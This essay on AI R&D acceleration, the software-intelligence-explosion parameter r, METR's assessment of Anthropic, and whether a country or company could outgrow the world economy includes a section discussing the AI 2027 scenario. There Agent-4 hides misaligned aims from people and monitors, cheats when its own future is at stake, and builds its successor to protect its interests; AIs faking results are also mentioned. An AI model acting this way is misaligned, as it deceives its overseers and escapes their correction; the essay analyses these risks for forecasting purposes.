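Software efficiency is how much useful AI work a company gets out of each chip. If it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easy improvements come first, so each further doubling takes more research than the last. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought compared these two effects using *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Researchers can try to measure *r*, which gives them a way to study Bostrom's question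 about recalcitrance.

Suppose a company has done 100 units of research so far and its AIs can now do another 100 in three months. If *r* is 1.2, doubling the total makes the software 2.3 times as efficient, so the AIs work 2.3 times as fast. The next doubling takes 200 more units, which they finish in 2.6 months, and the 400 after that take 2.3 months. If *r* is 0.7, the first doubling makes the software only 1.6 times as efficient. The next 200 units then take 3.7 months, and the 400 after that take 4.5 months.

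This example treats each improvement as arriving all at once. If software improves continuously, each doubling of efficiency takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before, since the total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) while the AI workforce doubles. The table assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes three months.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | Thousandfold gain takes |
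|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 3.6 years | 13.4 years |
| 1 | The same | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 1 month | 19 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 4 days | 10 months |

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden, also of Forethought, estimated that *r* would start somewhere between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2, and expected it to fall as software approached its limits. On that basis, they thought there was about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

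Their range includes almost every possible outcome. At 0.4, each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last, and the loop would end almost immediately. The historical data don't narrow the range much. Epoch AI estimated *r* at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for image recognition, but AI researchers had more chips every year, so it is hard to tell how much progress they would have made with a fixed number.

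### Experiments need chips

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, most of it on experiments and models it never released, and only a small part on the final training runs of the models it did release. If a company gets a million AIs that can do research but no extra chips, most of them may have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

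Alexander discusses this argument in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. The scenario's defenders reply that better researchers get more out of the same chips. About half of AI's improvement since 2020 has come from better algorithms, so if algorithms improved ten times as fast while the number of chips stayed the same, AI would still improve five times as fast. Sceptics answer that finding better algorithms itself needs experiments.

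How much this matters depends on how well extra researchers can stand in for missing chips. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. It is zero if the two inputs are useless except in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and it gets larger as one can more easily replace the other. Suppose that researchers and chips contribute equally at the start and that the number of chips never changes. In the economists' standard formula, if σ is below 1, even an unlimited number of researchers can't speed up the work by more than

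2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

If σ is 0.5, research can never go more than twice as fast. The ceiling is 16 times at 0.8 and 512 times at 0.9, which is effectively no ceiling for this story. At 1 or above, there is no ceiling. A modest error in estimating σ can therefore change the forecast from an explosion to a mild speed-up.

Cheryl Wu and Parker Whitfill tried to measure how easily researchers can replace chips in 2025, using about ten years of data from four AI developers. With one set of assumptions, they got an elasticity of about 2.6, which means the replacement is easy. When they instead assumed that useful experiments have to be about as large as the biggest current models, they got one near zero. So the answer depends largely on whether small experiments are good enough. Some tricks that work on small models fail on large ones, which is why developers keep running large tests. But more efficient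 software reduces the computing power each test needs, and a researcher with good judgement skips many tests that would have failed.

*AI 2027* already accounts for a severe shortage of chips, which is why Agent-3's multiplier is disappointing. The jump from 4 to 50 comes mostly from Agent-4's better judgement about which experiments are worth running, along with its greater speed. The story depends much more on that judgement than on the number of copies, and judgement is also the ability with the least real-world evidence.

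### What Anthropic's figures measure

The leading AI companies are openly trying to automate their research. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, October 2026) covers a report on how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are working towards self-improving AI even as they warn of its dangers. Anthropic has published the most figures about its own progress, starting in June with *When AI builds itself*.

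By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. So people at Anthropic have largely stopped typing code themselves. But the eightfold increase is in the quantity of code, and Anthropic wrote that it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Much of the extra code is for jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes for one class of errors, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

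Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The models can be compared fairly because the task stayed the same. But the speed-up depends on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The task also has a fixed goal and an automatic score, so it doesn't test how well Claude chooses what to work on.

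Anthropic has two pieces of evidence about that choice. In one, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

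In the other study, Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude what it would have done next. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, models did better only about 20% of the time. Another copy of Claude judged the answers, so we should treat even these figures with some caution.

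Staff estimates are even less reliable. In March, 130 employees compared their output with and without AI, and the median estimate was about four times as much with it. But in an early 2025 trial described in METR's *June August 2025 progress report*, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, though they thought the tools were making them faster. The tools are far better now, so the trial doesn't show their current effect, but it is a good reason to distrust the survey.

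Anthropic sketched three futures. In the first, progress stalls because AI can't be trained to have good judgement or because chips and power run short, and today's abilities gradually spread through the economy. In the second, AI does most of the work of AI development while people choose the direction and check the results. Companies of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or more, though the steps left to people would limit the pace, as code review already does at Anthropic. In the third, AI systems design their own successors, and progress goes as fast as the supply of computing power allows. Anthropic thinks the first is unlikely, the second is where things are heading, and the third is plausible.

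In September it added *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development at the time, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). The economy writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend and projected that an AI would lead most of the research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But people tend to hand over the easiest tasks first, so the last quarter of the work may take much longer to automate than the first.

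### An outside estimate

None of these figures shows whether the models themselves are improving faster. METR tried to find out by sending staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on models, chips and headcount. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

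Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

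*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computing didn't explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. The remaining evidence is one company's scores over one year, on tasks with clear answers.

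*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much researchers' effective labour must have grown if AI progress has doubled in speed. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If chips for experiments matter about as much as researchers do, effective labour must have grown by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because the easy ideas are also running out sooner, Cotra settled on about ten times, as if every researcher were working ten times as fast. Anthropic staff informally put it at about twelve.

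Cotra's figures give a little evidence about how much the shortage of chips limits research. An elasticity of 0.5 would cap the gain at two times, so if algorithms are improving two to three times as fast, chips can't be limiting research quite that much. But METR said it wouldn't be surprised if overall progress had sped up only 1.3 times, which is below even that cap. No one has yet seen a software intelligence explosion either, because Anthropic's stock of chips kept growing while its AIs improved. The same pace could come from an *r* below 1, with new chips making up the difference.

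Even so, few outsiders had expected so large an effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build better AIs.) METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

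### How the forecasts have moved

The forecast dates for the AI 2027 scenario have changed several times, in both directions. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. (With more data, the estimate rose to about 75% in July.) At 65%, going from fully automated programming to superintelligence would take from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of happening within 2027.

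AI then improved at programming faster than they had expected. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that in August the group started basing its forecasts on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, which brought the dates slightly closer again.

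METR's assessment made the biggest difference. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR was right, AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. At that point a company would rather fire every human researcher and rely on its AIs than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The July figure of 75% is consistent with the five-month lead because the 75% averages many predictions about AI, while the lead reflects only how much AI speeds up research at one company.

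It is fair to be wary of forecasters who change their minds this often, though they publish their reasons and admit when they were wrong. Paul Christiano's view has changed too. He argued in 2014 that a small group was unlikely to outpace the rest of the world, but Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that he now gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

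Ege Erdil, who used to work at Epoch AI and is now at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought him together with Kokotajlo in November. Erdil gave a software intelligence explosion a 10% to 20% chance of happening within three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil accepts that the feedback loop exists but doubts that a fixed pool of chips and data could keep it going through many tenfold improvements. His median date for full automation of work is 2040.

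That is a long way off by the standards of this debate, but much sooner than Erdil used to expect. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes an earlier conversation in which he expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to transform economic growth, because he thought acting competently over long periods was far harder than doing well on narrow tasks. The milestones aren't identical, but the gap between sceptics and believers has clearly narrowed.

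Part of the remaining disagreement is about whether AI research resembles mathematics, where AI has advanced very quickly because a computer can check the answers. Cindy Wu wrote that most of the work in AI research is turning vague goals into scores that an AI can't cheat on. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied that the field already has good general measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game.

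Patel also answered the worry that progress depends on data that AIs can't produce. A study he funded compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in basic training than better designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial examples. AI researchers do this without expertise in other fields, so an automated researcher probably could too. This answer seems reasonable for abilities that come from text, but less convincing for skills such as running a shop, which agents still do badly and where a useful test can take months.

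### Whose lead, and whose AI

Even a large software explosion doesn't by itself give one company control of the world. The company also has to maintain or widen its lead over rivals, and whether it can again depends on *r*. Suppose two companies follow the same curve three months apart, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months. When the leader completes that doubling, its software is twice as efficient as its rival's. If *r* is 1.2, the leader's software is 6 times as efficient after 19 months and about 41 times as efficient after 24, although the leader is still only three months ahead. If *r* is 0.7, the leader's advantage shrinks to 1.25 times by month 24.

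This calculation assumes that neither company learns anything from the other, but earlier leads in time shrank mainly because rivals did learn. Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals could learn from it, since it told METR that its redactions were aimed at "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Patel reports that Christiano fears China could steal a superintelligence during the explosion, after which the American companies couldn't risk slowing down even if their own models were going wrong. He wants them to pause work on algorithms until they can protect their secrets.

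The theft also keeps DeepCent close enough that OpenBrain's AI has to bargain with it, so the scenario ends with one AI because of a merger, not because the leader outgrew everyone else. Without the theft, OpenBrain would have had a better chance of winning outright but less reason to rush.

Research speed then has to turn into other kinds of power. A company whose software became a thousand times more efficient would still own the same buildings and robots, and Anthropic notes that recursive improvement alone needn't change industrial production immediately. In the scenario, the AI overcomes this limit because two governments, each afraid of the other, build factories for it and put it in charge of them. A government that kept its AI out of the army would make it much harder for the AI to gain such power, however fast its research.

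All of this could make OpenBrain's directors, or the American president, the most powerful people in history. For the AI to gain that power instead, it must have aims that differ from theirs, hide them from people and monitoring programs that can read its work, and pass them on to the models that replace it. Passing them on is hard because an AI that designs its successor has the same trouble as human developers in giving it exactly the right aims. If the AI can't solve that problem, a cleverer successor is as risky for it as for its makers, and it has a reason to slow the research down. Kokotajlo and his co-authors assume that Agent-4 solves the problem by studying its own workings and then designing Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests.

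The evidence from 2026 is about speed, and it fits either outcome. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly behave well towards people. They also discussed whether misbehaviour would slow the research down. It probably would to some extent, because AIs that fake results, as some of DeepMind's simulated mathematicians did, are poor researchers. But Agent-4 does excellent research and cheats only when its own future is at stake, which a company would find much harder to notice.

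In the scenario's other ending, the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off Agent-4, confirms that it was scheming, and trains new models whose reasoning people can read. The research then speeds up again with an AI that does what it is told. The committee members end up controlling a superintelligence, with very little to restrain them.

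## A country or company that outgrows the rest of the world

A company that wins the research race still has to build factories, power stations and robots. In *AI 2027*, two frightened governments do most of that building. In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson asked whether the country that leads in AI could keep growing until it produced over 99% of world output, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He called the essay speculative and set aside the question of whether other states would step in to stop the leader.

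### Why bigger economies might grow faster

For most of history, extra food supported extra people, and some of those people found better ways to grow food. World output therefore grew faster as it got bigger, though very slowly at first. This feedback loop broke when people in richer countries began having fewer children. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses the loop and its end to explain why growth sped up over 10,000 years, and why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the past 150.

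AI that could do all mental and physical work would bring the loop back in a faster form. Today a country gains little by building factories that nobody can staff. With such an AI, it could spend part of its output on chips and robots, which would produce more output to spend on more chips and robots. If technology stayed the same, doubling the machines would double output, and output would grow at a fast but constant percentage rate. But some of the AIs would do research that improved the technology, so doubling the machines would more than double output. The percentage growth rate would then rise over time, which is called *superexponential growth*.

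Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, worked out when this happens. In their model, output is *Y* = *AK*^β. *K* is the stock of machines, including the ones that do what workers used to do, *A* is the level of technology, and β measures how much extra output comes from extra machines. Technology improves at the rate

(1/*A*)(d*A*/d*t*) ∝ *A*^(−φ) *I*^λ,

where *I* is investment in research, λ measures how well extra research pays off, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth is superexponential if

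λ/φ + β > 1.

With a standard estimate of how fast ideas have been getting harder to find, the condition holds for β as low as 0.68. At that value, doubling the number of machines raises output by only about 60%, so the result holds even if a good deal of the added machines' work is wasted.

Davidson's essay uses a simple superexponential curve:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is the number of years, and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any time is *k* times current output, so an economy that is twice as big grows at twice the percentage rate. Suppose that two blocs start with 60% and 40% of world output, don't trade with or copy each other, and each follow the curve with *k* = 1/3000.

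| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 100 | 55 | 65% |
| 40 | 300 | 86 | 78% |
| 49 | 3,000 | 115 | 96% |

The larger bloc grows at 2% a year at first, 10% by year 40, and 100% by year 49. Its share of world output passes 99% about three months before year 50, when the formula makes its output infinite. The smaller bloc never shrinks and ends up almost three times as rich as it began.

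Growth in the real world would level off before then. This curve is also steep, because the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. If the growth rate rose by only a quarter with each doubling of output, the larger bloc would take about 155 years to reach the point it reaches here in 50.

The smaller bloc is always 25 years behind the larger one, like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars on the motorway ramp. Davidson used the same idea to estimate how fast growth must become. At today's growth rate of about 3%, an economy that is 50% bigger than another is 14 years ahead of it. If both speed up until they double every two years, that 14-year lead becomes seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as big. In general, once output doubles every *d* years, a lead of *L* years makes the leader 2^(*L*/*d*) times as big.

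| Leader's starting share | Lead in time at 3% growth | Doubling time needed to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 8 months | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 14 years | 2 years |
| 70% | 29 years | 4 years |

A comfortable majority would therefore be worth far more than a bare one.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading and the other countries kept trading with one another, they would grow like a single economy three times its size. On the curve above, the American share would fall from 25% to about 1% in 39 years. Davidson accepted this objection and concluded that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

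He thought the leader in AI could outgrow the rest of the world. Between 1500 and 1900, Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to 8%. If the United States' output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, its share would rise from 25% to just over 70%. The same gain would give China two thirds. But Britain's gain took 400 years and an empire, and by 1900 the United States had already overtaken it with the help of British inventions. The rest of the world can also supply the customers and raw materials for an eightfold gain much more easily when the country starts at 1% of world output than when it starts at 25%.

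The other way to get a majority is through allies. Forethought puts the United States at about 25% of world output, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, Britain at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%. That comes to 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority even if only Australia left. With so thin a margin, its economy would have to double every five weeks to reach 99%, unless its lead in AI had already increased its share.

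No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips are the hardest to make alone. Davidson imagined that a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would keep that share and still be on course to outgrow the others. It could threaten to cut off trade to bargain for better terms, or it could reduce its trade gradually and grow a little more slowly for a while.

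This answer works much better late in the process than early. An economy that doubles every year makes up a threefold loss in 19 months, while one that doubles every 30 years needs almost half a century. Davidson's assumption that both sides lose equally also favors the leader, since the other side would lose less than the leader if it had the only working chip-making machines.

### Copying the leader

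Davidson found technological diffusion the most convincing objection. In the twentieth century, Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States because they could adopt methods others had already worked out. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model in a similar way, copying and improving on American training techniques. Davidson also thinks OpenAI made reasoning models much easier to reproduce just by announcing its own, o1. Countries and companies can also copy technology they buy or rent, for example by taking a robot apart or training their own model on an AI's answers.

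To stop this, the leading government would have to ban many sales that make its own companies rich. Davidson thought companies would resist, because AI is worth most where it can direct workers and machines, and most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States. In his example, American AIs tell workers in Germany how to use German factories to build better robots. Those robots then build the next generation in Germany too. If several AI companies compete for the contract, the German manufacturers may also keep most of the profit, and the German government can tax it.

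He concluded that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He suggested this might happen if a small group seized power in an AI-enabled coup and forbade any trade that helped foreigners, or if the United States and its allies extended their existing export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. In both cases the leading country would have to accept being poorer for a time, which democracies seldom do.

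Kokotajlo disagreed that secrets would be hard to keep, because leaks and spying depend on people, who don't speed up along with the AIs. If one country's AIs made progress at a hundred times the normal pace, its rivals' engineers would still need months or years to understand a new machine, and by then it would be obsolete. He also expected leaks and spying to decline sharply once AIs did the research, because no human would know the important secrets and no human spy could join the team. He thought even a small country could outgrow everyone else if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

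Davidson agreed that spying would decline, but thought countries learn more from what companies sell and publish. He also pointed out that AI can speed up copying as well as invention, since a copier starts with the same tools plus a finished example. Kokotajlo was imagining followers that had only human engineers or AIs that were months out of date, while Davidson was imagining followers that could rent AIs about as good as the leader's.

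Kokotajlo's version is plausible during a fast software intelligence explosion. Davidson estimated that in a scenario like *AI 2027*, a six-month lead could mean a millionfold difference in effective computing power, and he conceded that a follower might then be too slow to copy anything useful. But he expects the software explosion to run out of easy gains eventually, after which others would catch up in AI. By then the leader would need to own more than half of the factories and robots that matter, so its success depends largely on how fast it could build them.

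Davidson's last objection is that outgrowing the world sets a dangerous precedent. If 100 people each controlled 1% of output, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and after seven rounds only two people would be left. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson answered that allies might share an ideology that holds them together, or use AI to make promises they can't break, and that a single country could prevent its regions from splitting off. He's probably right about a single country. An alliance would have more trouble, because its members would give up trade now in return for a promise about a world in which one of them might not need the others.

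### Taking resources in space

A leader could also take things that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would control almost everything. Davidson wasn't sure that claiming such resources would change anyone's share. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, unless the first to arrive could keep others out.

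A country could still make a temporary lead permanent even if it took the solar system's resources only in proportion to its share of world output. Suppose a country has 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. When technology eventually reaches its limits, other countries catch up and the lead disappears. But if the country had taken 90% of the solar system in the meantime, its rivals would still have only a ninth of its resources after catching up in technology.

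People now use roughly a ten-thousandth as much power as sunlight delivers to the Earth, so the economy could double about 13 times before its energy use matched that sunlight. But a race to claim places in space could start much sooner. In a November podcast from Forethought (2026), Davidson and Avi Parrack discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Good orbits are scarce, the first country to work in space gets the most practice, and anything it builds there doesn't have to be launched. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking that country's equipment, or by attacking its launch sites.

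They also discussed whether control of space could break nuclear deterrence. This matters to the whole argument because greater output alone doesn't give a country control of others. The American economy is already about 15 times as big as Russia's, but Russia's nuclear weapons still prevent the United States from dominating it. Parrack expected the United States to build the means to overcome nuclear weapons from space but choose not to use them.

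### How fast factories could copy themselves

The best evidence on physical growth comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder used government tables that record what each of 402 American industries buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to forecast how much steel the country would need in 1950, and he was off by only about two percent. Binder replaced all the workers in the tables with chips and robots, then asked how fast the economy could grow if it used its output to expand.

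By one estimate, an economy in which robots replaced workers would double about every year, even with no new technology. Robots would be a small part of the cost. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. The economy grows slowly now because people consume about four fifths of what they produce and can't manufacture workers for new factories. If people still consumed half of what the robot economy produced, it would double every 20 months.

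Getting started would take longer, since robots and the machines that make them are scarce. Binder expected electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. Cheap oil would run out after a few doublings, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. A reader commenting on *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, the first of Binder's more technical posts, suggested that chip production would be the real limit. Binder replied that chips were too small a part of the total to hold growth back for long, but admitted that he hadn't looked at them in detail.

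In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, Binder assumed that the robot economy could change its production methods. It could drop offices and driver's cabs, and build cheap machines that wear out quickly, because a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles in a year. It could also go back to production methods from 1947, which used more labour and fewer machines. These changes cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, and he thought the economy couldn't grow much faster using existing methods.

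Construction delays are one reason. Suppose each new machine takes three months to start work. In an economy that doubles every month, output grows eightfold during the wait, so the machines already running have to make eight times as much as they would if new ones started immediately. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which is about as fast as anyone builds a large plant today.

Binder's result also helps a leader less than it seems to. With fixed technology, growth is exponential, so a big robot economy grows no faster in percentage terms than a small one. Binder noted that a two-year head start would give a country four times the production of an otherwise equal rival if both double every year. But to reach 99% of their combined production, it would need a head start of more than six and a half years, which is longer than the Soviet Union took to copy the atomic bomb.

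A country could also pull ahead by saving more. If one country reinvested everything and doubled its output every 12 months, and another reinvested half and doubled every 20, the first country's output would double relative to the second's every 30 months. From an equal start, it would have 99% of their combined output after about 17 years. This might favour authoritarian governments, which can hold down consumption. China already invests around 40% of its output, about twice the American share. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 conversation, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill considered whether such a country could still come out ahead in industry after losing the race to AGI.

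They also suggested that having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance, because output takes 30 years to double at the recent pace of growth. But this holds only if the extra output comes from better technology. By the same rule, the United States would be 90 years ahead of Britain, though its output is larger mostly because it has more people. A country that made more robots, as in Binder's calculation, would have a larger army without more advanced technology.

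### Could one company do it?

Davidson also considered whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else, then keep it by buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's mental labour, but it would still need factories, machines and buildings. Davidson estimates that the world has about $400 trillion worth of these, four times its yearly output.

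No company could buy half of that. Davidson generously assumed that a company acquires $1 trillion worth and then has nine months before a rival catches up in AI. If its stock doubled every month, it would grow by a factor of 2⁹, to $512 trillion, which is more than everyone else's combined. The table shows the results of slower doubling if the rest of the world doesn't grow.

| Doubling time | Company's capital after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
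|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 6 months | $2.8 trillion | 4.3 years |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

Davidson expected a doubling time of about one year just after AGI, so he bet against the company outgrowing the rest of the world. Binder's faster methods would shorten the doubling time to around six months, which is still far too slow. Only a large advance in technology, such as the molecular factories Yudkowsky had in mind, could produce monthly doubling.

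Davidson later revised this part of the argument. He now thinks the calculation should start just after the software intelligence explosion, when the company's AIs would be far better than the first AGI and could design far better robots. The cases he found most plausible have a lead of about six months, roughly $250 billion of physical capital, and a doubling time that starts at about one month and keeps shrinking. With steady monthly doubling, $250 billion would grow to only $16 trillion in six months. It would pass $400 trillion in that time only if each doubling were about 13% quicker than the one before. Davidson still thinks the company probably wouldn't outgrow the rest of the world, but he is less confident than before.

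A company would be easier to coordinate than a country, and it could refuse any deal that would help its rivals catch up. But it would depend on suppliers who know it is in a hurry. ASML, for example, could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI could get around this by buying the supplier, hiring its staff or stealing its data. Davidson doubted it, because such firms already guard against theft and keep much of their knowledge offline or in people's heads. The government would also have strong reasons to intervene once a private company began to outbuild it.

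If everyone else got equally good AI before the company had passed them, the company would probably fall further behind. The rest of the world would own more machines, build more in the next round, and learn more from building them.

### The economists' doubts

Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much. Davidson argued in 2021 that world output might grow by over 30% a year at some point this century. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, reviewed his report and called such growth very unlikely. Davidson had pointed out that growth had already risen tenfold, from about 0.3% to 3%, so it might do so again. Jones answered that the ratio depends entirely on the figure chosen for ancient growth, which was close to zero, and that history clearly shows only a rise of three percentage points. Davidson replied that someone in 1600 could have used the same reasoning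 to wrongly rule out growth of 3%.

Jones mainly argued that bottlenecks would slow growth. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Such machines made food so cheap that agriculture fell from about half of the economy to a few percent, and people spent their money on things that are harder to improve. AI could have the same effect. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but they wouldn't make the journey faster. Jones also expected pilots, doctors and the owners of old equipment to resist changes that made their skills or equipment worthless.

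Jones calculated that if AI did half of all tasks and became infinitely productive at them, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson calculated a fourfold rise, using an elasticity of substitution of two thirds, which he considered standard. Both gains are limited, but for this growth story it matters who gets them. If the United States alone became four times as productive, its share of world output would rise from 25% to 57%, more than the rest of the world combined. With Jones's 50% gain, its share would rise to only a third.

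The strongest version of the bottleneck argument so far comes from two Stanford economists, Charles Jones and Tonetti. Their model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) treats tasks as links in a chain, so output can never be much greater than the weakest link allows. They estimate that since 1950, machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each performs. Growth has come mainly from moving more tasks to machines. If AI continues this pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, income becomes infinite, but only in about 2060, because the last weak links limit output until machines take them over too.

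They asked ChatGPT which tasks industry had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". Their results also depend on how soon AI can do the remaining tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that in the fastest case, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

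*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which better technology in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. If AI fully automates software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, growth in the model becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as automation advances quickly enough. Trammell and Korinek reviewed the earlier literature and found that automating production so that machines can copy themselves would raise growth dramatically in almost any model, but automating research alone might not.

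Binder thinks the bottleneck argument is irrelevant because he is counting steel, machines and power stations, not the dollar value of output. Haircuts may become a large part of spending without slowing the factories. He also argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. Retraining them would take time, but if a country with 25% of world output were the only one to achieve that growth, its share would rise to 87%.

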